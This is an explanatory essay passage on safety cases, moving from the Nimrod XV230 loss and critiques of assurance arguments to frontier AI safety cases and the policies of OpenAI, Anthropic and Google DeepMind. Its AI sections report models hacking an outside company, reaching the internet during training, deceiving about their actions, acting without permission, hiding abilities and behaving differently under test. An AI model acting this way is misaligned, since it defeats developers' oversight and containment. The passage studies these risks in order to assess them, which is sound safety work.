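The hazard list included the danger from the pipe as Hazard H73. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and that H73 was both. BAE deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team then classified H73 as "tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

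### The assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Anyone who believes that will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a warning.

Thirty years without a particular kind of fire is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the 3/p rule, it shows with 95% confidence only that such fires would happen in the fleet less than once every ten years on average. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so the record for refuelling overflows was only about 16 years long, which rules out only rates above about one every five years.

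The RAF had also already lost three Nimrods, one after bird strikes, one after mechanical failures and a fire, and one after a stall at low height. In November 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on a fourth. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been taken as a warning.

He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. His conclusion is convincing because the ministry had records of the leaks and the burst pipe, and crews had already seen fuel escape from the same valve during refuelling. However, he knew which hazard to examine, so hindsight makes finding it look easier than it was.

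### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for documents that reassure people without making anything safer. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, he complained of obscure language, routine outsourcing and "decorative 'shelf-ware'" (Haddon-Cave, 2017). His review described consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft they were writing about, and reports padded to justify an invoice. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to the Nimrod safety case.

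The same problem occurs outside the armed forces. The Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* reports that offshore safety cases run to 400 to 800 pages and suggests that few of the workers they protect will read one. A former railway inspector told an inquiry led by Lord Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

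Diagrams can make it harder to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in 2008 that colourful charts can dazzle both authors and reviewers. One of his examples is a box containing the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with a link to the hazard log as evidence. The box looks the same whether the engineers have dealt with every hazard in the log or left 40% of them open.

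A practical check is to ask what changed because somebody wrote the case. The offshore operators who moved their living quarters or spent £6 million on valves could answer. If nobody can name a change to the design, the procedures or the limits on use, then either the system was already very good or the exercise was mostly paperwork.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the trouble lies in the method itself. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, examined safety cases alongside other kinds of regulation, and she gave her main objection in a set of slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. It runs roughly as follows:

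1. People whose goal is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and interpret what they find in that light.
2. They can always find some such evidence and build an argument on it, whether or not the system is safe.
3. A persuasive argument for safety is therefore a poor basis for certifying a system.

Good's measure shows how serious this could be. Suppose developers can write a persuasive case for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. A persuasive case is then only about 1.2 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. That is a weight of 0.07, so the assessor learns almost nothing from the case.

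Leveson's slides also misrepresent the Nimrod inquiry by claiming that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws, budget cuts, and managers he named at BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ, and he thought a good safety case would have saved the aircraft. The accident shows that confirmation bias can ruin a safety case, but not that people would have been less biased without one.

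Leveson's critics reply that regulators exist to counter this bias. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on rigorous challenge by a well-qualified regulator, and that her paper largely ignores this. Wilkinson helped to build both regimes, so he is not neutral, but the same figures support his argument. If a reviewer exposes 80% of the persuasive cases for unsafe systems, only 16% of unsafe systems get through, and a safe system is about six times as likely to get through as an unsafe one. If the reviewer signs without reading, as QinetiQ did, that ratio stays at 1.2.

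Leveson doubts that review can do this much. In 2014, on a safety engineers' mailing list, she described a new air traffic control standard that a long list of American and European experts had produced and checked. She said her team easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis, and that its probabilities, especially those for human behaviour, had been "pulled from thin air". She argued that reviewers cannot judge whether a design meets a safety goal when the methods of analysis are inadequate. Her example is troubling, but it also counts against the alternative, prescriptive standards, because committees of experts write those too.

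Others in the discussion questioned whether bias is unique to safety cases. One participant pointed out that developers can select the evidence under any regime in which they supply it. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why bias was not rampant among the people who check airliner designs for the American regulator, many of whom work for manufacturers. The 737 Max crashes a few years later showed that these checks can fail too.

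### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to bring safety cases back in-house and rename them "risk cases". The new cases were to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The name was meant to change the author's task from declaring a system safe to explaining how it might cause harm and what people were doing about it.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence and other authorities reviewed the idea of a new name and rejected it. The Military Aviation Authority still requires a "safety case", and its definition still refers to a case that the system is safe. But regulators adopted many of Haddon-Cave's criticisms. The authority's manual reproduces his list of shortcomings, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation covers them in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors.

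A different name probably would not have saved XV230. BAE's hazard list was already a document about risk and included H73, but nobody had the time and authority to insist on an answer.

A stronger version of the idea is to have a separate team argue that the system is unsafe. An insulin pump's makers might pay outsiders to write the best possible case against approving it, and the assessor would read both cases. Confirmation bias would then be useful, because the second team would be looking for evidence of danger. This would work only if the outsiders could see all the evidence, including test results the makers would prefer to leave out.

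### Reporting only the passes

Leaving out results can defeat even a strict numerical threshold. Suppose an unsafe pump has a 20% chance of passing a certain test. The makers run the test five times, independently, and report only a pass. The probability that they have at least one to report is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

An unsafe pump therefore appears to pass 67% of the time. The table shows how confident the assessor should be that the pump is safe after a reported pass, assuming that a safe pump passes each test 90% of the time and that the assessor began with 50% confidence.

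| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe pump passes at least one | How many times as likely a reported pass is from a safe pump | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

An assessor who believes that only one test was run will be 82% confident that the pump is safe. That is enough to approve it under a sufficiency threshold of 80%, but knowing that five tests were run would justify only 60% confidence. If the complete record were one pass and four failures, it would be about 900 times as likely to come from an unsafe pump as from a safe one, and the assessor's confidence should fall to about 0.1%.

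The judgement can go wrong even when nobody lies. Engineers who are sure that a pump works will look for an explanation each time it fails a test, and may find that someone set up the rig badly. They see no reason to look for one when it passes, although a badly set-up rig can also cause a false pass.

The best protection is for the makers to register each test before they run it and give the assessor the full log. They may discard a result, but they have to explain why. If the assessor knows only that there were up to five attempts, a stricter test can compensate. To keep an unsafe pump's overall chance of a reported pass at 20%, each test must pass an unsafe pump no more than 4.4% of the time. If the assessor has no idea how many attempts there were, no correction is possible. Hiding results also invalidates the guarantee of Wald's sequential test, which assumes that every result counts.

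### Moving the threshold

Developers can also report every result and then change the standard. Suppose they agree in advance that the pump's cut-off must pass 299 tests without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 times. It fails once, and the team allows the failure because one in 299 is well below one in 100.

| Failures allowed in 299 tests | Chance of accepting a cut-off that fails once in 100 times |
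|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 42% |

The makers now have only 80% confidence in their original claim. They could keep 95% confidence by weakening the claim to less than one failure in 63, if the rest of the case still holds with the weaker claim. Either change might be reasonable if they state it openly. But if a team would also have allowed a second failure, it never really limited its risk of accepting a false claim to 5%.

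Something similar happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which Haddon-Cave compared with the Nimrod accident. Engineers found that hot gas was damaging seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. The shuttle kept coming back safely, so managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Each decision looked like a small step from the last, but managers would probably have refused the whole change if it had been proposed at the start.

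A threshold should sometimes change, for example when new information shows that a failure would do less harm than people had thought, or that patients have no other treatment. A useful test is whether the reason for the change would have persuaded the assessor before the results arrived. The test is easier to apply if the original threshold is in writing and someone other than the developer has to approve the change.

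### Deadlines and budgets

People usually have a reason for relaxing a standard. In 1998 a report on the Nimrod warned of conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The ministry's logistics organisation then had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. According to the review's *XV230 Chapter 13*, the conflict became "markedly worse" between 1998 and 2006. BAE rushed its work, and the project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case. Delays to the replacement aircraft also kept XV230 flying after it would probably have retired.

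The earlier threshold calculation shows how such pressure can affect a decision. If an unsafe pump would cause 90 deaths and a safe one would prevent ten, the assessor needs 90% confidence. Suppose a manager, perhaps without realising it, treats a missed launch date as equivalent to 20 deaths. The apparent benefit of approval rises from ten to 30, and the threshold falls to 90/(90 + 30), or 75%, even though the danger to patients has not changed.

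Writing the case too late can also distort the judgement. Kelly described the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after the design is final. If they then discover a problem, a redesign may be too expensive, so they argue that the system "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Engineers who start the case early can still change the design cheaply. Budget pressure can still affect the final decision, which is one reason to give it to somebody who isn't responsible for the budget. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority for this purpose, and the Military Aviation Authority now has that role.

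### Fallacies and the reviewers who miss them

Bias and pressure do their damage through particular mistakes in reasoning. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues compiled a list of these mistakes in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), drawing on general lists of fallacies and on a survey of real safety arguments. They wrote it for engineers without formal training in logic. Some of their fallacies fit the examples in this section closely:

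- **Arguing from ignorance** means treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, as in "we know of no fires caused by this pipe".
- **Omission of key evidence** leaves out support that the conclusion needs, such as the number of tests behind a reported pass.
- **Fallacious composition** assumes that a whole must have the properties of its parts. The Nimrod's valve and pipe each worked as designed, but together they could start a fire.

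Reviewers can use a list like this to look for fallacies, but it doesn't show how many they will still miss or whether two reviewers will find the same ones. The two reviewers of GPT-4's defeaters, described earlier, often disagreed about which objections were any good. The Hazards Forum complains that different inspectors, at different times, reach different verdicts on the same offshore installation. It reports this as the industry's experience, not as the result of a study, and some of those installations may have changed between visits.

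Disagreement between inspectors sets a minimum for their error rate. If two inspectors reach opposite verdicts on 20% of cases, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Agreement is less informative, because both may have made the same mistake.

Kelly thought the shortage of skilled reviewers was a trap. Organisations train people to write safety cases but often forget that others must be equally good at criticising them.

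### Do assurance cases work?

Leveson's other main complaint is that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work. Supporters of the method largely agree. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who all study safety cases professionally, call the evidence for the method's value poor.

They regard a 2017 review by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill for NASA as the main work on the question. It relied on existing publications, very few of which reported systematic experiments, and on interviews about people's own experience. It identified seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make certification more efficient. Another claim, that assurance cases are "successful where suitable", would be hard to disprove, since anyone can say after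 a failure that an assurance case was unsuitable there.

Other studies also rely mainly on opinions. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, who had six to 25 years' experience. On a scale from one to five, participants rated the value of assurance cases at an average of 3.86, both for communication and as a framework for thinking about safety. They rated all seven types of difficulty above three. One was that the method is too flexible, which lets a manufacturer overlook an awkward hazard or leave it out. People who find assurance cases useless may have been less likely to accept the invitation.

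Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that offshore safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so rigorously. Views were mixed about the effect on safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

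The most favourable figures come from accident records. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, reports that major accidents recurred in the North Sea until safety cases were introduced, and then stopped. He cites an estimate by the assurance company DNV that the accidents avoided would have cost more than twice as much as the safety cases and the resulting engineering work. The estimate assumes accidents would have continued at the old rate without safety cases.

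How much this record proves depends on the earlier accident rate. The offshore safety-case regulations date from 1992, about 28 years before Zotov wrote. If major accidents had previously happened once every 20 years on average, there would be a 25% chance of seeing none in 28 years even if nothing had improved. If they had happened every seven years, the chance would be only 2%. In that case something almost certainly improved, but the cause could have been the larger regulator or better equipment.

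Leveson's 2011 paper made the opposite claim, that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support the claim. Even a correct comparison would not show whether safety cases affect accident rates, because governments tend to require them in industries that are already dangerous.

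A controlled experiment would be far more informative, but a company is unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice. Habli and colleagues instead want researchers to observe engineers at work, develop competing explanations of how writing a safety case changes what people do, and test them against one another. Some explanations should be unfavourable to safety cases, such as that they only divert money from better safety work.

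### The alternative of prescriptive standards

Showing that safety cases do some good would not be enough, because the same effort might do more good elsewhere. The usual alternative is to make developers comply with detailed standards. Leveson prefers an approach like that of MIL-STD-882, an American defence standard that requires developers to carry out certain tasks, including hazard analysis, and to have their safety plan approved. The standard does not specify how to carry out the tasks, so it leaves developers more freedom than a rule requiring a one-metre rail on a cliff.

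SUBSAFE, the US Navy's certification programme for submarines, supports her view. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* contrasts it with a culture of paperwork. The navy lost about one submarine every three years to accidents between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE and has not lost a certified submarine since. The number of accidents expected at the earlier rate is much larger than in the North Sea case, so chance is an implausible explanation. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and submarines changed in many other ways over the period. Wilkinson adds that one organisation runs a few classes of similar submarine, whereas many companies operate offshore installations that are nearly all different. Detailed rules therefore suit the submarines better.

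Prescriptive rules have a practical advantage when inspectors are scarce. A participant in the 2014 discussion reported that American agencies had about 60 offshore inspectors for 3,500 installations, or nearly 60 installations per inspector. An inspector with that workload might check for required equipment, but could hardly examine 60 arguments, each several hundred pages long.

Rules also make some of the errors in this section harder to commit. If a standard specifies the test, the number of repetitions and the pass mark, a developer has less room to choose favourable evidence or lower the threshold later. But the developer may still hide failed attempts unless somebody watches the tests. The people who write the standard can also be biased, and any mistakes in it then apply to every product that follows it. A product can also comply fully and still have a hazard that they never considered.

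In practice most regimes combine goals with fixed rules. Ladkin pointed out that British law specifies in detail what an offshore safety case must contain, and Cullen had recommended both after Piper Alpha. For the Nimrod, a rule requiring fire suppression wherever fuel could reach a hot pipe would have given an inspector something definite to look for. But someone would still have had to work out where fuel could reach a hot pipe, and the safety case was supposed to answer that kind of question.

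## Safety cases for frontier AI models

AI developers took up safety cases before anyone had written detailed safety rules for their products. The method reached them in 2024, mainly through two papers. In March, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) proposed that before deploying a powerful AI system, its developer should argue that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, defined as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed the same for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It defined a "safe enough" system as one that does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

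Both papers recommended safety cases partly because older industries use them. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

### What a developer can argue

Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument, which a developer can combine.

| Argument | Claim | Main evidence | Typical weakness |
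|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it, or a user, tried. | Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking | The testers may not have brought out an ability that the model has. |
| Safeguards | The model may have the ability, but safeguards would stop it. | Attempts to defeat the safeguards | An attacker may try something the testers did not. |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but would not. | Its training, its behaviour and its internal activity | It may behave well only when it recognises a test. |
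| Deference | AI advisers that have earned trust judge the system safe. | The advisers' record | Their record may not cover questions this hard. |

In 2024 Anthropic thought inability was probably the cleanest argument for the models of the time. Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a test of hacking skill. To infer that it could not break into a well-defended company, the developer needs a sideclaim that the testers helped the model as much as a determined attacker would. To support this sideclaim, Anthropic suggested that testers read the records of failed tasks to see whether the model was really trying, train it on the test itself, and compare models of different sizes. If a larger model suddenly does worse than a smaller one, it may be hiding what it can do.

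An inability argument no longer holds once the model gains the ability in question. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached "critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its policy. For cyberattacks, a safety case for such a model has to rest on safeguards or trustworthiness.

### Anthropic's sketches

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) describes a hypothetical developer that can no longer rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe or sabotage the tests and monitoring meant to keep it safe. The evidence then becomes circular, because the developer needs tests to show that the model is not sabotaging the tests.

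One sketch tries to escape the circle by looking at the model's internal activity. The developer would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Find patterns of activity associated with deception or harmful plans.
2. Train three models to misbehave in different ways, and check that some of these patterns appear every time they do so.
3. Alter the activity of the real model so that it believes it is in a test, or believes that nobody is watching, and see whether its behaviour changes.
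4. Watch for the patterns in use, end any session in which one of the worst appears, and return to a weaker model if that happens more than a handful of times.

The developer must never use these patterns in training. If training punished a model for showing signs of deception, the model might become honest, or it might learn to deceive without showing them. A clean result would then be weaker evidence of honesty, because a deceptive model would be more likely to produce one than before. This sideclaim has no close counterpart for an insulin pump, because a pump does not adapt to the instruments used to test it.

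Three test models are also very few. If the method works on all three, the developer can be 95% confident only that it would miss fewer than 63% of such models (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05). Even this bound assumes the three resemble the models real training might produce.

Anthropic set no risk threshold, assigned no probabilities to the steps and judged that none of the safety case sketches fully succeeded. Unlike supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI, it also thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. The sketches were useful mainly as a list of the research needed before a safety case could succeed.

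### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published that month, reported that limited use of a model by the company's own staff had revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models do what their developers intend. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

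During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good attempts. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

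The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model. The guidelines call for three kinds of evidence.

| Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Have people and AI agents review the training tasks, stop graders from rewarding cheating, and track how often the model recognises a test |
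| Containment | Let partly trained models try to get out of their test environment, fix whatever they find, and keep records that nobody can alter |
| Monitoring | Catch the known types of misbehaviour reliably, and pause the run automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time |

Automated graders should also not see a model's written reasoning, for the reason that Anthropic kept its patterns out of training.

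A Chinese report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes who decides whether a training run can go ahead. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for holes in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case (a "defeater" in the language of assurance cases), the company must start a plan to pause every run the problem affects.

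These improve on a case that only its authors read. If three reviewers each had an even chance of stopping an unsafe run and judged independently, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time. But the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so the true figure would probably be lower.

The published accounts of the guidelines give no overall level of risk or confidence at which a run may start. They mention "blocking thresholds" for models that recognise tests, but give no figures. Because each of the three reviewers has a veto, the strictest reviewer in effect sets the threshold. If they privately want 90%, 95% and 99% confidence, the run needs 99%. Outsiders cannot know that number, and it can change when a reviewer is replaced.

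Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the guidelines a good list that would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he worries that they rely on listing the remaining risks. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. That would make the record more informative, because a hundred blocked escape attempts would be good evidence that the containment works but would also suggest that the model is misaligned.

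### From training to release

OpenAI's account of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), extends the approach to the rest of a model's life. It divides that life into research, staff use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains access to more systems, the safety case has to rely more on alignment, so evidence good enough for one stage may be too weak for the next.

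At each stage the company judges whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and reach. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review that judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

OpenAI's decision in late September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra gives some idea of what "sufficient" means in practice. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. Both reasons compare the model with the previous one. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the last is easy to apply and needs no agreed numerical threshold, but it supports a claim of safety only if the previous model was safe enough. It can also miss a danger that neither model's tests cover.

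OpenAI has also let in outsiders. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards, "complementing our safety cases". Apollo's part, as Mowshowitz describes it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, comes close to being a small assurance case. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

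- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during use by OpenAI's staff.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The last claim is a sideclaim for the two before it, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if nobody could have detected it. If Apollo finds the sideclaim weak, good results on the other two claims will not be enough to support the argument.

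The assessors' access has limits. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders the same access as an employee.

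### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The main developers' policies all define levels of dangerous ability and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the comparison in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) show how the three companies described the standard and the decision in 2025.

| Company | Standard for accepting the risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
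| OpenAI | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |
| Anthropic | Risks from misaligned models are at "acceptable levels" | Serious cases go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors |
| Google DeepMind | Risks are at a manageable level | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold |

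Levels of ability are different from sufficiency thresholds, though the two are easily confused. A level such as "can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets" marks the point at which a developer needs better safeguards. Neither the levels nor the phrases in the table specify how good the evidence for those safeguards must be.

The companies have since taken somewhat different directions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level, and before some large internal deployments. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports, the first of which runs to 104 pages and covers the catastrophic risks one at a time. According to the review in *Anthropic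 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some risks are conspicuously missing, and a section called "Risks Not Considered" should explain why they were left out. Whether a hazard list is complete is an old problem, and such a section would at least let readers challenge each omission.

### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now call for large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It focuses more than SB 53 on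 how developers decide that a risk is acceptable. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and report to the EU why each covered model meets them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Before releasing a model, OpenAI records why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. This record resembles a short safety case that lists its main defeaters. OpenAI also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may find ways to get more out of the model. It describes its tiers for manipulation, and most of those for loss of control, as exploratory.

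Under the framework, a harm is severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. Unlike HSE's guideline for accidents that kill 50 or more, the framework sets no maximum probability. Whether a model has reached a new tier depends partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Neither California nor the EU code replaces that judgement with a number, so developers still set their own thresholds. However, the public or a regulator can now see more of the reasoning.

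### Complaints from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They object most to cases that rely mainly on tests at deployment. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, and that passing a bird-strike test is one step in the argument. Many AI cases instead claim that a model is safe because its developers looked for problems at the end and found none. An engineer would also want to know what went into the training data, how developers chose the training methods, and whether managers considered the risks of a new design before building it.

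They also found a published sketch with evidence attached directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. A test can show that a model failed certain tasks, but concluding from this that there is "no risk" takes several steps, each with a sideclaim that an assessor could dispute.

Clymer and Buhl and their colleagues justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. The third complaint is that this justification works only if AI developers adopt the practices those industries rely on, such as managing hazards from the first design to the end of a system's life. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case, which covers deceptive models and dangerous weapons knowledge and sets out the controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards.

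AI developers could reply that engine designers know which decisions make an engine safe, but nobody has comparable knowledge about training a model. Feakins and colleagues accept that few agreed standards exist. A company may document every training decision and still not know what the model will do, so testing the finished model provides the most direct evidence available.

This is a good reason for AI cases to rely more on tests than other cases do, but not for leaving out evidence about development, because the same test result can justify very different levels of confidence depending on how the model was trained. Suppose, for illustration, that careless training produces a deceptive model 20% of the time and careful training does so 2% of the time. An honest model always passes a set of tests, and a deceptive one passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive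 is about 7% if the training was careless and about 0.6% if it was careful.

OpenAI's guidelines, published six months after the paper by Feakins and colleagues, partly address the complaint. They call for evidence about training tasks and graders, where a model might learn to cheat. They don't extend beyond training, so someone still has to connect them to the case for release.

### Would risk reports be better?

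Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, accepts that developers should disclose their reasoning but thinks a safety case is the wrong form for it. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that each company publish a report of all the evidence about its current and near-future catastrophic risk, whichever way that evidence points. His objection has two parts:

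1. Writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe, so they become less likely to look for evidence that it is not.
2. Companies will write bad safety cases, and "this case is poor" will not alarm governments or the public enough to make them act.

The first part is Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias, applied to AI. The second is specific to AI. An offshore operator whose case fails is not allowed to run its platform, but an AI developer can still publish the failed case unless its own rules or a regulator stop it. A report that puts the risk at 5% might cause more alarm than a weak argument that the risk is low.

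Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the versions AI researchers have written and not to the method. They compare those versions to the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned. Their description of a good safety case is fair, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies under commercial pressure will write. The Nimrod's safety case was paper safety even though it came from an industry with decades of experience.

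The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Greenblatt would let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where the rest of the report could criticise it. He also thinks they should announce when they can no longer make a convincing one. OpenAI's dissents instead attach criticism to a safety case. The main document's name, whether safety case, risk case or risk report, probably matters less than whether its critics can see all the evidence and whether outsiders can read the criticism.

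Safety cases may have another use even if they do not settle whether a model is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* cites Lucas Teixeira and colleagues, who think safety cases can help theorists, engineers and policy makers work together, because each group can see which part of the argument its work would support.

### Why the threshold is harder to set

A frontier AI model could cause far larger losses than a pump or an aircraft. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, a standard risk assessment would treat the severity as infinite. They suggest that Britain's ALARP principle eases the problem, since a developer could stop reducing the risk once the cost of further measures became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But that comparison needs a finite value for the harm. If the loss is infinite, so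 is the benefit of any reduction in its probability, and no cost is disproportionate, so somebody has to choose a limit before the principle can be applied.

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt considers a standard under which a company's total contribution to existential risk over its lifetime stays below 0.25%. If the company makes 20 major decisions of equal risk, each may add a risk of about 1 in 8,000. Suppose that a model carries no such risk if its safety case is right and a 10% risk if the case is wrong. Each decision then needs about 99.9% confidence in the case. Barrett and colleagues got a confidence of 21.8% when they tried their method on part of an AI safety case, using invented inputs. Greenblatt does not expect companies to meet such a standard.

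Operating history is little help. If a developer replaces a model after two months without a catastrophe, the 3/p rule excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 18 catastrophes a year. Pooling the records of many models lowers that figure, but it requires a sideclaim that the old models resemble the new one, and developers build new models to do more than the old ones. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's stages are a little like the gradual growth of an airliner fleet, since staff use a model before the public does, and the July failures show that the middle stage can reveal problems that tests miss. But the 20 September incident happened during training, before any of those stages could produce a record.

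Unlike metal fatigue, the hazards of frontier AI can also work against the assessment. Attackers look for gaps in a model's safeguards, and a capable model might do the same or behave differently when it recognises a test. Security engineers routinely deal with intelligent opponents, but Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields and that engineers have found it hard to transfer the method from one to the other.

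Developers mostly judge their own safety cases. OpenAI's reviewers are its executives, its board committee and outside assessors see only what their roles and agreements allow, and a dissent depends on someone being willing to write it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called mishandling of sensitive information. They dispute that account and say the terms for outside assessors make it easy to hide problems. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, argues that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that OpenAI mostly fixes problems after they appear.

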